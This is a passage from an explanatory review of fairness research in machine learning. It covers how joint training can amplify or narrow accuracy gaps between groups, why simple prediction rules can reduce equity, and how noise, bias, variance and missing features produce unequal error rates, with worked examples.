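where σ² is the noise and φ, here below 1, is the number of features divided by the number of examples from that group. With 100 features and 400 examples, the error is σ²/3. The variance of the features does not appear in the formula, so two groups with equal noise and equal numbers of examples have equal errors. The joint model still has a gap because the groups' rules conflict. Dividing that gap by almost nothing gives an enormous ADD, even if the gap itself is modest.

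The peak at equal numbers of features and examples has another cause, which is that the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, including the noise. This fit usually requires some very large weights, which make predictions for new people erratic. With still more parameters, many settings fit the data perfectly, and even a tiny penalty on large weights selects one with small weights, so the error falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

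A joint model has twice as much data as each separate model, so it reaches this point at twice the number of parameters. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, half from each group, and more than 10,000 features. The theory then predicts:

| Parameters (m) | Gaps | ADD |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer than 5,000 | joint and separate gaps almost equal | about 1 |
| 5,000 | separate gap at its peak | below 1 |
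| 10,000 | joint gap at its peak | above 1, at its highest |
| Far more than 10,000 | both gaps level off | above 1 |

Changing only the model's size can therefore make it widen a gap that it would otherwise narrow. Comparing models trained on different amounts of data explains only part of this effect, because ADD stays above 1 well past both peaks. ADD levels off at an especially high value when the numbers of features and examples are close. When there are fewer features than examples, the joint gap usually shrinks as the model grows, but does not always disappear.

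The team checked these predictions in simulations with 400 training examples. The formulas closely matched the average results, but individual runs varied widely in settings where the gaps were large.

They also studied two groups with the same true weights. One group supplied 90% of the data and the other 10%, and some features varied only in the smaller group. In some settings, the smaller group's error stayed higher however large the joint model became. So a gap can persist even when both groups follow the same rule. Under-representation contributes in this case, because only the smaller group's data contains information about the weights on those features.

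### When joint training helps the noisier group

Sharing a model can also narrow a gap. Subramonian and colleagues showed this with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green at random. The two colours were the groups, and the task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In the training data, the team flipped 5% of the labels on red digits and 25% on green digits. They then trained convolutional networks, a common type of image model, on each colour separately and on both together.

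As training continued, the gap between the separate networks became much wider than the gap within the joint network. According to the theory, each separate model's extra error is proportional to the noise in its own labels, because red and green digits have the same shapes and the same true rule. This error is 0.025V for red and 0.125V for green, where V is the common factor, so the gap is 0.1V. The joint model has about the same error on both colours because it also learns to classify green digits from the more reliable red labels. When the team raised the noise in the green labels further, the gap between the separate networks generally grew, while the gap within the joint network stayed low.

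Unequal noise does not always have this effect. The paper also considers two equal groups whose features have different distributions, with most of the information in a few features in one group and more spread out in the other. If c is the noise in the group with spread-out information divided by the noise in the other group, then under certain conditions

ADD ≈ c / |c − 1|

At c = 5, the ratio in Colored MNIST, the formula gives an ADD of 1.25, so joint training widens the gap, while at c = 0.2 it gives 0.25, so joint training narrows it. An auditor who knows only that one group has noisier labels therefore cannot predict whether a shared model will widen or narrow the gap. At c = 1 the ADD is infinite, again because the separate gap is zero.

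In the medical imaging experiments in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, wrong labels harmed a group if the model could easily tell it apart. Colored MNIST seems to conflict with this finding, because red and green digits are easy to tell apart. The type of error may explain the difference. In the medical data, all the wrong labels marked sick people as healthy, so a model that recognised the group could learn to underdiagnose it. In Colored MNIST, labels were flipped in both directions and only for a minority of green digits, so the correct label was still the more common one for every shape, and the network would not have benefited from learning a separate rule for green digits.

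In one case in the medical experiments, the model became less accurate for the group with correct labels. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a separate rule for each sex, which left the correctly labelled group with less useful data. If so, that group lost the benefit that the green digits got from sharing.

### The favoured group can change during training

The calculations so far compare finished models. A related line of work follows the gap through training. It began with *Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the teacher-mixture model. In this model, each group is a cloud of points with its own centre and variance. Each group also has its own teacher, a linear rule that labels its points +1 or −1, though the two teachers can be similar or identical. A single linear classifier, the student, learns from both groups.

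In their analysis of fully trained students, groups of equal size could still have unequal accuracy if their variances differed. A group that supplied only 10% of the data could even have the higher accuracy if its points lay close together, whereas low variance was a disadvantage in the one-feature example. A likely reason is that closely clustered points can lie mostly on one side of their teacher's boundary. Nearly all of them then have the same label, and the student can do well by guessing it.

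Separate models were not a reliable remedy. When the two teachers were similar, splitting the data tended to lower accuracy for the smaller group, which had learned from the larger one. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues proposed a compromise that trains one network per group and adds a penalty for differences between their parameters:

(γ/2)‖W₁ − W₂‖²

With γ = 0 the networks are fully separate, and with a very large γ they are almost one shared model. An intermediate value narrowed the gap in the theoretical model without lowering accuracy for the larger group. Preliminary results on celebrity photographs were similar. The method requires each person's group label, or at least an estimate of it from the data.

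Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, followed a student through stochastic gradient descent, with each example used only once. They proved that, with very many features, the student's progress approaches the solution of a set of differential equations, which they solved exactly. The solution shows that the student learns different properties of the data at different speeds. The characteristic times for learning the direction between the groups' centres and for learning the teachers' rules are

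τ(centres) = 1 / (η(v + Δ)) and τ(rules) = 1 / (ηΔ)

where η sets the step size, v measures how far apart the centres are and Δ is the average variance within the groups. In one example v was 16 and Δ was 0.1, which makes the first time 161 times shorter than the second. Both groups had the same teacher, and the direction between the centres was a spurious feature that predicted 90% of the labels. The student relied on it first, then moved away from it and learned the teacher's rule almost perfectly.

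When the groups also differ in size and variance, the student can favour each of them in turn. In another example, group A supplied 75% of the data and had a variance of 0.1, while group B supplied 25% and had a variance of 0.5. Training had three phases:

1. Label imbalance within the groups mattered first. Group A was larger and its labels were more lopsided, so its error fell faster.
2. Variance mattered next. Group B had more of it, and its error dropped below group A's.
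3. Group size mattered last. Group A's error became the lower one again.

The error curves therefore crossed twice. With small steps, the group with the larger p√Δ ends up with the lower error, where p is the group's share of the data and Δ is its variance. This value is 0.75 × √0.1 = 0.24 for group A and 0.25 × √0.5 = 0.18 for group B. The same quantity determines which group has the lower error in the one-feature example.

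If the two clouds have the same centre, the phase of label imbalance disappears and the curves can cross only once. Jain and colleagues traced the crossing in this case to the size of the student's weights, which start small and grow. The best size is smaller for the group with more variance, so once the weights pass that size, this group's error rises while the other group's error continues to fall.

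This crossing is in squared error, which depends on the size of the scores. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes the squared error but not the sign of any score, so it cannot change accuracy. The crossing matters for fairness only if it also appears in the groups' actual error rates.

Jain's team trained a two-layer network to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated. The digits 0 to 4 formed one group and 5 to 9 the other, and the team made one group's images stronger, which corresponds to a higher variance. When that group made up only 10% of the data, it was ahead early in training but fell behind later. When the groups also had different proportions of rotated digits, the lead switched twice. The lead also switched twice in deeper and wider networks trained on synthetic data.

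The evidence from photographs of people is more limited. The team fitted a new final layer to a pretrained ResNet-18 and used CelebA's recorded attributes as both labels and groups. The group with higher accuracy changed during training for some pairs of attributes, such as when predicting bangs in blurry and sharp photographs. Several other pairs showed no reversal, and the published curves come only from pairs that did. The results show that a reversal can happen in a standard image task, but not how often.

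The phases also do not directly explain amplification, because the experiments did not compare the joint model's gap with the gap between separate models. The phases do show that measuring k at a single point in training can be misleading. A developer who stopped in the second phase could conclude that group A needed help, while one who continued to the third could conclude that group B did.

### Does longer training increase amplification?

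In both the ridge theory and the image experiments, joint training can widen a gap between balanced groups. Their results on model size are also fairly consistent. Bell and Sagun found that making ResNet-18 wider reduced k almost to 1. In the theory, ADD often falls from a peak as an overparameterised model grows further, although it can level off well above 1.

The theory predicts that stopping training early would reduce amplification, but the experiments suggest the opposite. Subramonian and colleagues modelled training for a time t by setting the penalty λ to 1/t, so longer training means a weaker penalty. In overparameterised models, ADD started near 1, rose with training and then levelled off. In models with fewer parameters than examples, it usually fell below 1. In the image experiments, however, k peaked early, at around 1.2, and then fell to just above 1.

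Part of the disagreement arises because the theory represents the start of training as a very strong penalty, which forces every prediction close to zero in both joint and separate models. The joint and separate gaps are then the same, so ADD has to start at 1. In a real network, the easy group's accuracy can rise while the hard group's is still near chance, so ADD can peak early.

Substituting 1/t for λ is also approximate. An earlier result guarantees that the error during idealised gradient training is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge model, and the two errors were much closer in the cases tested. But ADD is a ratio of differences between errors, so a small discrepancy in each error could matter a great deal when the amplification is only 20%.

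A deeper difference is that the random mixing of features stays fixed in the ridge model, and training only decides how much weight each mixture gets. A real network changes its internal features as it learns, which is how it moves from simple patterns to complicated ones. The theory therefore leaves out the process that Bell and Sagun proposed as the cause of the early peak.

The Colored MNIST experiment followed a real network during training, but it is inconclusive on this question. Its groups differed in label noise rather than in the complexity of their patterns, and each network trained for only 80 steps.

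Later work gives some support to longer training, but for groups of unequal size. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) analyses gradient descent when the groups differ in both size and variance. Training tends to produce a predictor that captures mainly the majority's features, and the paper derives a minimum amount of further training needed to get beyond that predictor. Stopping as soon as average performance looks good could therefore leave the model with more to learn about the minority.

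Because the results are mixed, a fixed rule about early stopping would be hard to justify. Developers can instead save the model at several points in training and compare the groups' errors at each. To measure amplification, they also need to train separate models, which takes more compute.

### What linear models leave out

A ridge model with no activation function cannot learn a curved boundary, so it cannot prefer a straight boundary to a curved one. Yet it can still have an ADD above 1 with balanced groups and no spurious correlation. Finding a k above 1 in a neural network, as in the image experiments, therefore does not show that simplicity bias caused it.

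The ridge theory also does not fully explain the image experiments. In its balanced examples, the groups have different true rules, so no single linear rule can be right for both. In Bell and Sagun's task with flowers and mammals, every picture had one correct label, so a sufficiently flexible rule could be right for both groups. The line in the one-feature example had to compromise between two rules, but ResNet-18 fitted all the training pictures, so its gap on new pictures did not come from such a compromise.

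Linear models can represent difficulty in a limited way, for instance by spreading one group's information over more features. They cannot represent the case that motivated the experiments, in which one group needs a simple boundary and the other a complicated one. Adding nonlinear units without training them from their random values does not fully solve this. Subramonian and colleagues cite a proof that such models often fail to learn even a single ReLU, one of the most common units in neural networks. They propose extending their method to very wide networks in which training adjusts every layer.

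The existing formulas are also difficult to apply to real data. They require estimates of how each group's features vary together and how noisy its labels are, and these estimates are least reliable for small groups. The formulas also assume that features are roughly normally distributed and complete, but records about people often have missing values.

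## Prediction rules kept simple on purpose

Designers sometimes deliberately leave information out of a prediction rule so that people can understand and check it. For example, a college might rank applicants on grades alone, or a court might use a checklist of three questions. This differs from simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple patterns even when their designers didn't intend it. The designer of a checklist knows what information it omits but may not know whom the omission affects.

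Simple prediction rules can make selection less fair, although people often expect them to help because an auditor can read them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that, under their assumptions, every simple rule can be replaced by a more complicated one that selects better applicants and also more applicants from the disadvantaged group. They also proved that simplifying a rule gives its user a reason to consider group membership, even when membership has no bearing on the outcome.

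### Dropping one feature

In an invented example, 200 applicants with good grades (a = 1) compete for 120 places at a college. Of these applicants, 100 belong to an advantaged group A and 100 to a disadvantaged group D. Applicants who also wrote a strong essay (b = 1) have a 90% chance of finishing the degree, and the others have a 50% chance. These chances are the same in both groups, but 80 applicants in group A wrote a strong essay and only 40 in group D did.

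If the college stops reading essays, it can no longer tell these applicants apart. Each gets the average score of 0.74, and a lottery decides. If the college then looks at group membership, the scores become:

- group A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82
- group D: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

It would then admit everyone in group A and hold a lottery in group D for the last 20 places. The table gives the expected number of admissions under each rule.

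| Rule uses | A, strong essay (80) | A, weak essay (20) | D, strong essay (40) | D, weak essay (60) | Share from D | Finish degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades and essay | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 33% | 90% |
| Grades only | 48 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 50% | 74% |
| Grades and group | 80 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 17% | 79% |

Dropping the essay lowers strong writers' chance of a place from 100% to 60% in both groups. Weak writers gain, and because group D has more of them, its share of places rises. Once the college considers group membership, strong writers in group D have only a 20% chance, while all weak writers in group A get in.

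### What counts as a simple rule

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, every applicant has a list of features x and a true value f(x), such as the chance of finishing a degree. Two applicants with the same features have the same true value, whatever their group. An organisation ranks the applicants by score and admits them from the top down. Efficiency is the average true value of the people it admits, and equity is the share who come from group D.

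A simple rule sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same score, which is the average of their true values. Each cell fixes some features and leaves the rest open, as in "good grades, any essay, either group". This definition covers short decision trees, which apply a few yes-or-no tests in sequence, and rules that use only a few features. At least one cell must combine applicants with different true values, since otherwise every applicant's score would equal their true value.

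The definition excludes some short scoring rules. For example, a checklist that adds two points for good grades and one for a strong essay is a linear score, and its values need not match the true averages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether their results extend to linear scores.

They assume a strong form of disadvantage. Let μ(x, A) and μ(x, D) be the shares of the population that have features x and belong to each group. Whenever f(x) > f(x′),

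μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D)

In other words, the ratio of group A's representation to group D's must rise with every step up in true value. In the college example, this ratio is 80/40 = 2 for strong essays and 20/60 = 1/3 for weak ones. The model also assumes that every combination of features occurs in both groups, and that different sets of applicants don't have equal averages by coincidence.

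### Why a better rule always exists

They count one rule as an improvement on another if it is at least as efficient and as equitable however many people the organisation admits, and both more efficient and more equitable for at least one such number. They proved that every simple rule can be improved in this way.

The proof is easiest to follow for a cell that mixes the groups. Among the people in the cell whose true value is above its average, some of the best belong to group D. Moving a few of them into a new cell raises their scores, so they move up the ranking. Efficiency and equity both rise because everyone who moves up is better than the old cell's average and belongs to group D.

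If the college in the example read only group D's essays, it would first admit that group's 40 strong writers and then fill the other 80 places by lottery from the remaining 160 applicants. Group D would get 70 places instead of 60, and 77% of the students would finish instead of 74%.

For some cells, the proof instead moves weak applicants from group A down the ranking. The hardest case is a rule whose mixed-value cells each contain only one group. The disadvantage condition then guarantees that somewhere an applicant from group A outranks an applicant from group D with identical features, and the proof adjusts their positions. The better rule may have to treat applicants with identical features differently at random. Kleinberg and Mullainathan gave an example of a rule, from a slightly broader class, that no other rule can improve on without such randomisation.

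The improved college rule benefits group D as a whole but lowers its weak writers' chance of a place from 60% under the grades-only rule to 50%. Strong writers in group A also have a 50% chance, while equally strong writers in group D are certain to get in.

The rule also uses group membership, which the law may forbid the college to consider. Without that information, the college has to choose between the two aims. Giving more places to strong writers raises the graduation rate but lowers group D's share, because most strong writers belong to group A. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend using group membership partly because a "group" can be defined by something organisations already consider openly, such as coming from a poor area. They also argue that lawmakers need to know the disadvantages of a ban.

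Another limitation is that the construction could favour either group. If the college read only group A's essays, it would raise the graduation rate to 81% and group A's share of places to 72%. The theorem shows that a simple rule wastes information that someone could use to help group D, but it doesn't show that a more complicated rule would help group D by default. The most accurate rule in the table, which uses everyone's essays, gives group D the smallest share of places of any rule that ignores group membership.

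### Why simplifying makes group membership useful

Suppose the college cares only about graduation rates. If it reads essays, it gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group, because grades and essay together determine the chance of graduating. If it stops reading them, group membership provides information about the unread essay. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that group membership becomes informative in this way under every rule that ignores it and merges people of different value into one cell. Under the disadvantage condition, group A has the higher average value in each such cell, so splitting the cells by group always raises efficiency and lowers equity.

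A lower overall average for group D does not guarantee this. In one of their examples, the average true value is 0.182 in group A and 0.174 in group D. Yet group D has the higher average both among people with a certain feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among people without it (0.05 against 0.047). Adding group membership to a rule that used only that feature would make the rule both more efficient and more equitable. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses once the data are split.

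Group membership can even be more useful than a feature that affects the outcome. In another of their examples, people succeed if they have at least two of three features. Each feature is present in 90% of group A and 10% of group D, and the groups are the same size. An organisation admits half the applicants and may check only one fact about each. If it checks their group, about 97% of the people it admits will succeed, compared with 91% if it checks any one of the features.

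Hiring provides some evidence of this effect. "Ban the box" policies stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a large field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly where such policies took effect. A common interpretation is that employers relied more on race when they could no longer see criminal records. The experiment supports the mechanism because the policy removed one feature from the decision, but the decisions were made by people, so it does not measure how often simple algorithms trigger the effect.

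### Other definitions of fairness

Equity in this model is the share of places that go to group D, so even a perfect predictor could have low equity. Agarwal (2021), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, replaced this measure with a weighted count of errors. Rejecting a good applicant from group D or accepting a bad one from group A counts at least as much as the corresponding error in the other direction. For rules that ignore group membership, Agarwal proved, without assuming the disadvantage condition, that a rule that does better on the new measure still exists.

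Reading only group D's essays improves the college's results on this measure too. Errors that harm group D fall from about 37 to 24, while errors that harm group A rise from about 53 to 60. The total falls, and errors that harm group D count at least as much as errors that harm group A.

The result does not hold for every definition of fairness. The grades-only lottery satisfies equal opportunity exactly, because students who would succeed have a 60% chance of a place in both groups, so no rule can be fairer by that standard. Reading only group D's essays would change those chances to 50% in group A and 77% in group D. But the grades-only score is not calibrated by group, since a score of 0.74 is too low for group A and too high for group D.

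In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) asked when a regulator should ban an input. In their model, the regulator can ban an input or blur it, for instance by reporting a test score only as a broad band, and someone else then builds the most accurate algorithm from what remains. They measure unfairness as the gap between the groups' error rates. If the algorithm may use group membership, banning any other input that could change a decision is worse than blurring it, however much the regulator cares about fairness. If the algorithm may not use group membership, some regulators would do best to ban test scores.

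The case for simplifying prediction rules depends partly on the law. A research brief in the UCLA Anderson Review points out that when US universities could no longer use affirmative action, some had a new reason to drop test scores.

### The case for simple rules

Supporters of simple rules value them for reasons the theorems leave out. An applicant can check whether the college recorded the right grades and see what would have changed the decision. Anyone can see that the college ignores essays, and can object. People often depend on explanations produced afterwards to understand a complicated model's decisions, and these can mislead. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), cites work in which researchers produced fair-looking explanations for an unfair model.

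None of this changes the admissions table, where a strong writer from group D still has a 60% chance of a place even if they can read the grades-only rule. Openness helps more with the incentive problem, because an auditor would notice if a published rule used group membership. But the organisation would still have that incentive and could use a proxy such as postcode instead. Liang and colleagues cite economic models in which organisations barred from using group membership turned to proxies, which made admissions less efficient and less equitable.

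Supporters also argue that simple rules are often almost as accurate as complicated ones, especially on tabular data (records arranged in rows and columns). In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability in public policy problems. But they also found that the supposedly interpretable models were no easier to explain, which weakens the case for giving up any accuracy to use them. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) reports that using shallow decision trees often reduces accuracy only slightly.

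The theorem guarantees that a better rule exists but not that it is much better, so the loss from simplifying may be trivial. But even when overall accuracy is similar, the loss may be concentrated in a small group. If dropping a feature changes the decision for 2% of applicants, overall accuracy can fall by at most two percentage points. If all those applicants belong to a group that makes up 5% of the total, accuracy for that group could fall by 40 points.

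A stronger reply is that the theorem compares a simple rule with one built from the true averages, which nobody knows. Developers have to estimate those averages from past cases, and a detailed rule may have only a handful of cases in each cell. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that, for this reason, a simpler model often predicts new cases better. So whether a real organisation would do better with a more complicated model is an empirical question.

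### What the empirical studies found

The available studies compare particular models on particular data, and their results vary. Ferry and colleagues describe a study that changed the number of features available to a classifier and measured the gaps in approval rates and in equal opportunity. The effect of adding or removing features depended mainly on how strongly group membership, the other features and the outcome were correlated.

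Evidence from lending is less favourable to simple models. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study of consumer loans, some groups of mostly complex models did better than mostly simple ones on several measures of disparity, although the ranking depended on the measure. FinRegLab, a research organisation, found that adjusting a narrow set of features to reduce disparities improved fairness little or not at all. Some explanation tools also reliably identified the important features in complex lending models, so lenders may not need a simple model to get useful explanations. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of simplification, because the models differed in other ways too.

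A simple rule can also include fairness constraints. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) used Swiss records to assign unemployed people to training and job programmes with a short decision tree. Adding fairness constraints lowered average employment chances only slightly, but some types of jobseeker gained and others lost.

Some designers compromise with hybrid models, which decide clear cases by short rules and send the rest to a complex model. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) tested four such methods on data about criminal defendants, income and employment. In several settings, the rules handled nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. With one method, African-American defendants were generally less likely than others to get a decision from the rules.

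The team then modified two of the methods to limit this difference to five percentage points in the training data. In tests on new defendants, the difference shrank with little effect on accuracy. The constraint often narrowed gaps in equal opportunity as well.

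## When one group's outcomes are harder to predict

A college that ignores essays does so by choice, but information is often missing because nobody recorded it or because the record is inaccurate. This can affect one group more than another. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why a model may do worse for one group. The model may be less accurate than it could be for that group, in which case a better model or more examples could help. Or the achievable accuracy may itself be lower for that group, in which case retraining on the same features cannot bring it level with the others.

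### Bias, variance and noise

Petersen's team built on *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018), which splits each group's error into three parts. Suppose we train the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of past cases.

- **Noise** is the error of the best possible prediction from the recorded features, also known as irreducible error.
- **Bias** is the error that comes from the difference between that best prediction and the model's average prediction across the samples.
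- **Variance** is the error that comes from individual models' predictions scattering around their average.

In an invented example, loan applicants with the same recorded features have a 70% chance of repaying. If repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, the best prediction is 0.7, and its average squared error, called the noise, is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Suppose half the possible training sets produce a model that predicts 0.7 and the other half produce one that predicts 0.5. The average prediction is 0.6, so the bias is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. Each model's prediction is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance is also 0.01. The noise, bias and variance add up to a total error of 0.23.

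Averaging each part over everyone in a group gives N, B and V for that group. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

The same formula works for error rates, except that variance reduces the error where a model's usual prediction is wrong, because scatter sometimes produces the right answer by accident. The three differences can also cancel, so the gap can be zero even when one group has noisy outcomes and the model fits the other badly.

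The remedy for a large difference in bias is a more flexible model, and for a large difference in variance it is more examples. For a difference in noise, Chen and colleagues proved that no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it gets new information or predicts less accurately than the best possible model. The best possible model has no bias and no variance, so its gap is |N₀ − N₁|. If the second group's applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, their noise is 0.09, and the best model has a gap of 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12. Without new information, removing that gap requires adding 0.12 to the second group's error. Petersen and colleagues call this levelling down and consider it especially undesirable in health care.

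Real models rarely reach this limit. Developers can usually reduce some of a model's bias and variance, which may narrow the gap without harming anyone. Chen's team therefore recommends looking for such improvements before constraining a model to have equal error rates.

The three parts are harder to estimate than to define. Resampling the training data gives an estimate of variance, but estimates of noise rely on assumptions about the data that may be wrong. Comparing two models on the same data avoids part of this problem because the noise is the same for both and cancels out.

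### Would more data help?

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the number of training examples n grows. Chen and colleagues assumed that, once n is large enough, each group's curve follows a power law:

error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here α and β describe how much the error can fall and how fast, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. To estimate them, a developer trains models on random subsets of different sizes, measures each group's error on held-out cases and fits the formula to the results.

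In an invented example with β = 0.5, groups B and C look equally badly served at 1,600 examples per group:

| Examples per group | Group A (0.10 + 2/√n) | Group B (0.10 + 4/√n) | Group C (0.15 + 2/√n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 14% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 10.4% | 15.2% |

More data almost closes the gap between A and B but leaves the gap between A and C at five points. Group C needs better features or a more flexible model. The curve alone cannot show which, because δ includes both noise and any bias that remains with unlimited data.

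Extrapolating such curves is risky. At practical sample sizes the shrinking term often dominates, which makes δ hard to estimate. Error also doesn't always follow a power law. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), it can fall exponentially under strong assumptions, such as a clear margin between the classes, and even a simple classifier can improve suddenly. Extrapolation is harder still when groups share a model, because the model learns about each group partly from the others. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how to model a curve that depends on both the number of examples and their demographic mix.

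Chen's team tried the method on three tasks. The first was to predict from US census records, with sex left out, whether each of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Whether men or women were harder to predict depended on how error was measured. The error rate was about 8.5 percentage points higher for men, with a wide margin of 6.9 points either way, but the model missed a larger share of the high-earning women (45%) than of the high-earning men (39%).

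Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men and women in missed high earners by 40%. The fitted curves implied that even with unlimited data, gaps of about 4 points in missed high earners and 8 points in false positives would remain. One method estimated noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. The lower noise for women does not necessarily mean that the features described them better. Only 9% of women outside managerial jobs were high earners, so guessing "low earner" for all of them would have been wrong just 9% of the time.

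Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other jobs, the figures were 54% and 46%. The researchers suggest that the features may explain managers' pay better for men, and that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories might help.

In the second task, they predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 71% of the data but did not have the most accurate predictions. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, but very different error rates. The differences were largest for certain illnesses, such as cancer, where error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. More data narrowed some but not all of the gaps between groups.

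The third task was to predict a book's rating from the text of a review. The average squared error was 0.22 for books by men and 0.36 for books by women. Here the curves suggested that more reviews of books by women could eliminate the gap.

### Difficulty depends on the features collected

Noise always depends on which features are recorded. Suppose half of the applicants with a 70% chance of repaying have always paid their rent on time and have a 95% chance, while the other half have a 45% chance. A lender who also records rent payments can tell them apart, and the noise falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. The applicants were harder to predict because the lender had not collected a feature that mattered for them.

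In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found evidence of this in a widely used US credit score, using data from a panel of 50 million consumers. The score's area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above one who defaults. The AUC was 7% lower for minority mortgage applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

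Lenders never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson instead checked whether those applicants later fell behind on credit cards, car loans or home-equity loans. Falling behind on these debts is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default, but the two were closely related among approved applicants.

They then trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. Training a separate model for each group or giving the smaller group more weight had virtually no effect on the gap in accuracy. In Bell and Sagun's terms, this suggests an amplification factor close to 1. Differences in the files explained about half the gap. Minority and low-income applicants more often had short histories, few accounts or past defaults, and such files are less informative about the future. The rest of the gap may come from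 differences in which missed payments lenders report, or in how exposed people are to unexpected losses.

A thin credit file is partly a result of earlier lending decisions. People who cannot borrow build no record of repaying, so lenders remain uncertain about them. Using an economic model of mortgage lending, Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for both groups would reduce disparities in approval rates by up to half.

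Missing values have a similar effect. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach while keeping error rates nearly equal across groups. On complete versions of two standard datasets, existing fairness methods already came close to this limit. The researchers then randomly erased 10% of one group's feature values and 10%, 50% or 70% of the other's. As they erased more of the second group's data, a leading fairness method lost accuracy. The limit also fell, because the dataset held less information for any algorithm to use.

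When an organisation calls a group "inherently harder" to predict, the difficulty may therefore come from the features it chose. Collecting more features has drawbacks, including a loss of privacy, and some outcomes will stay unpredictable whatever anyone records. But the organisation cannot rule out the existence of a better feature using only the data it already has.

### When equal measurement error affects groups unequally

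In the cases so far, the model has had worse information about one group than another. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, showed that a gap in loss between groups can arise even when measurement error is the same for everyone, the data are unlimited and both groups share the same true function.

Suppose a college wants to know each applicant's true ability z but sees only an exam score x = z + u, where u is random error with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Two groups of equal size have average abilities of +1 and −1, and ability has a variance of 1 within each group. Over all applicants, the variance of ability is 2, because the distance between the groups' averages adds another 1. The best linear predictor that ignores group multiplies the exam score by

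variance of z / (variance of z + variance of u) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3

An unusually high score is probably partly due to luck, so the predictor pulls every score towards the overall average of 0. As a result, the stronger group's average prediction is 2/3, which is 1/3 too low, and the weaker group's is −2/3, which is 1/3 too high.

If the predictor can use group membership, it pulls each score towards that group's own average instead. The slope becomes 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2, and the predictions are x/2 + 1/2 for the stronger group and x/2 − 1/2 for the weaker one. Both groups' predictions are now right on average. But two people with a true ability of 0, one from the stronger group and one from the weaker, receive average predictions of +0.5 and −0.5.

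A third option is to use the raw exam score.

| Prediction | Squared error in each group | Average misjudgement (stronger, weaker) | Average prediction when true ability is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 for both groups |
| Best line ignoring group | 2/3 | −1/3, +1/3 | 0 for both groups |
| Best line using group | 1/2 | 0, 0 | +0.5 and −0.5 |

The raw score avoids both kinds of unequal treatment but has the largest error. An auditor who compared only squared errors would find no gap between the groups in any row. This changes if the groups differ in size. If the stronger group makes up 80% of applicants, the predictor that ignores group pulls scores towards an average much closer to that group's own, and its squared error is 0.55 for the majority and 0.90 for the minority. Groups with different variances can also have different errors.

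Testing each applicant more often would help, but testing more applicants would not, because the example already assumes unlimited data. Averaging four independent exams cuts the variance of the error to 1/4, and in the original example with equal groups, the average misjudgement falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that dropping a feature can make group membership useful. Khani and Liang's result is closely related, since dropping a feature is like measuring it with infinite noise. Khani and Liang tested their theory by adding random noise to real data. For crime rates in US communities, the difference in squared error between groups grew as they added more noise. For law students' grades, the difference between races grew only when the model ignored race. The difference between the sexes hardly changed, as the theory predicts for groups with similar averages, variances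 and sizes.

The exact formulas apply only to linear predictors and to random error that is independent of ability. An exam that systematically underestimates one group's ability would cause further problems.

### Base rates and error rates

Groups can also have different error rates simply because the outcome is more common in one of them. Chouldechova's 2017 proof that an imperfect model cannot then satisfy both calibration and equalised odds rests on an identity that links four quantities:

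FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate is p. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom it does not flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

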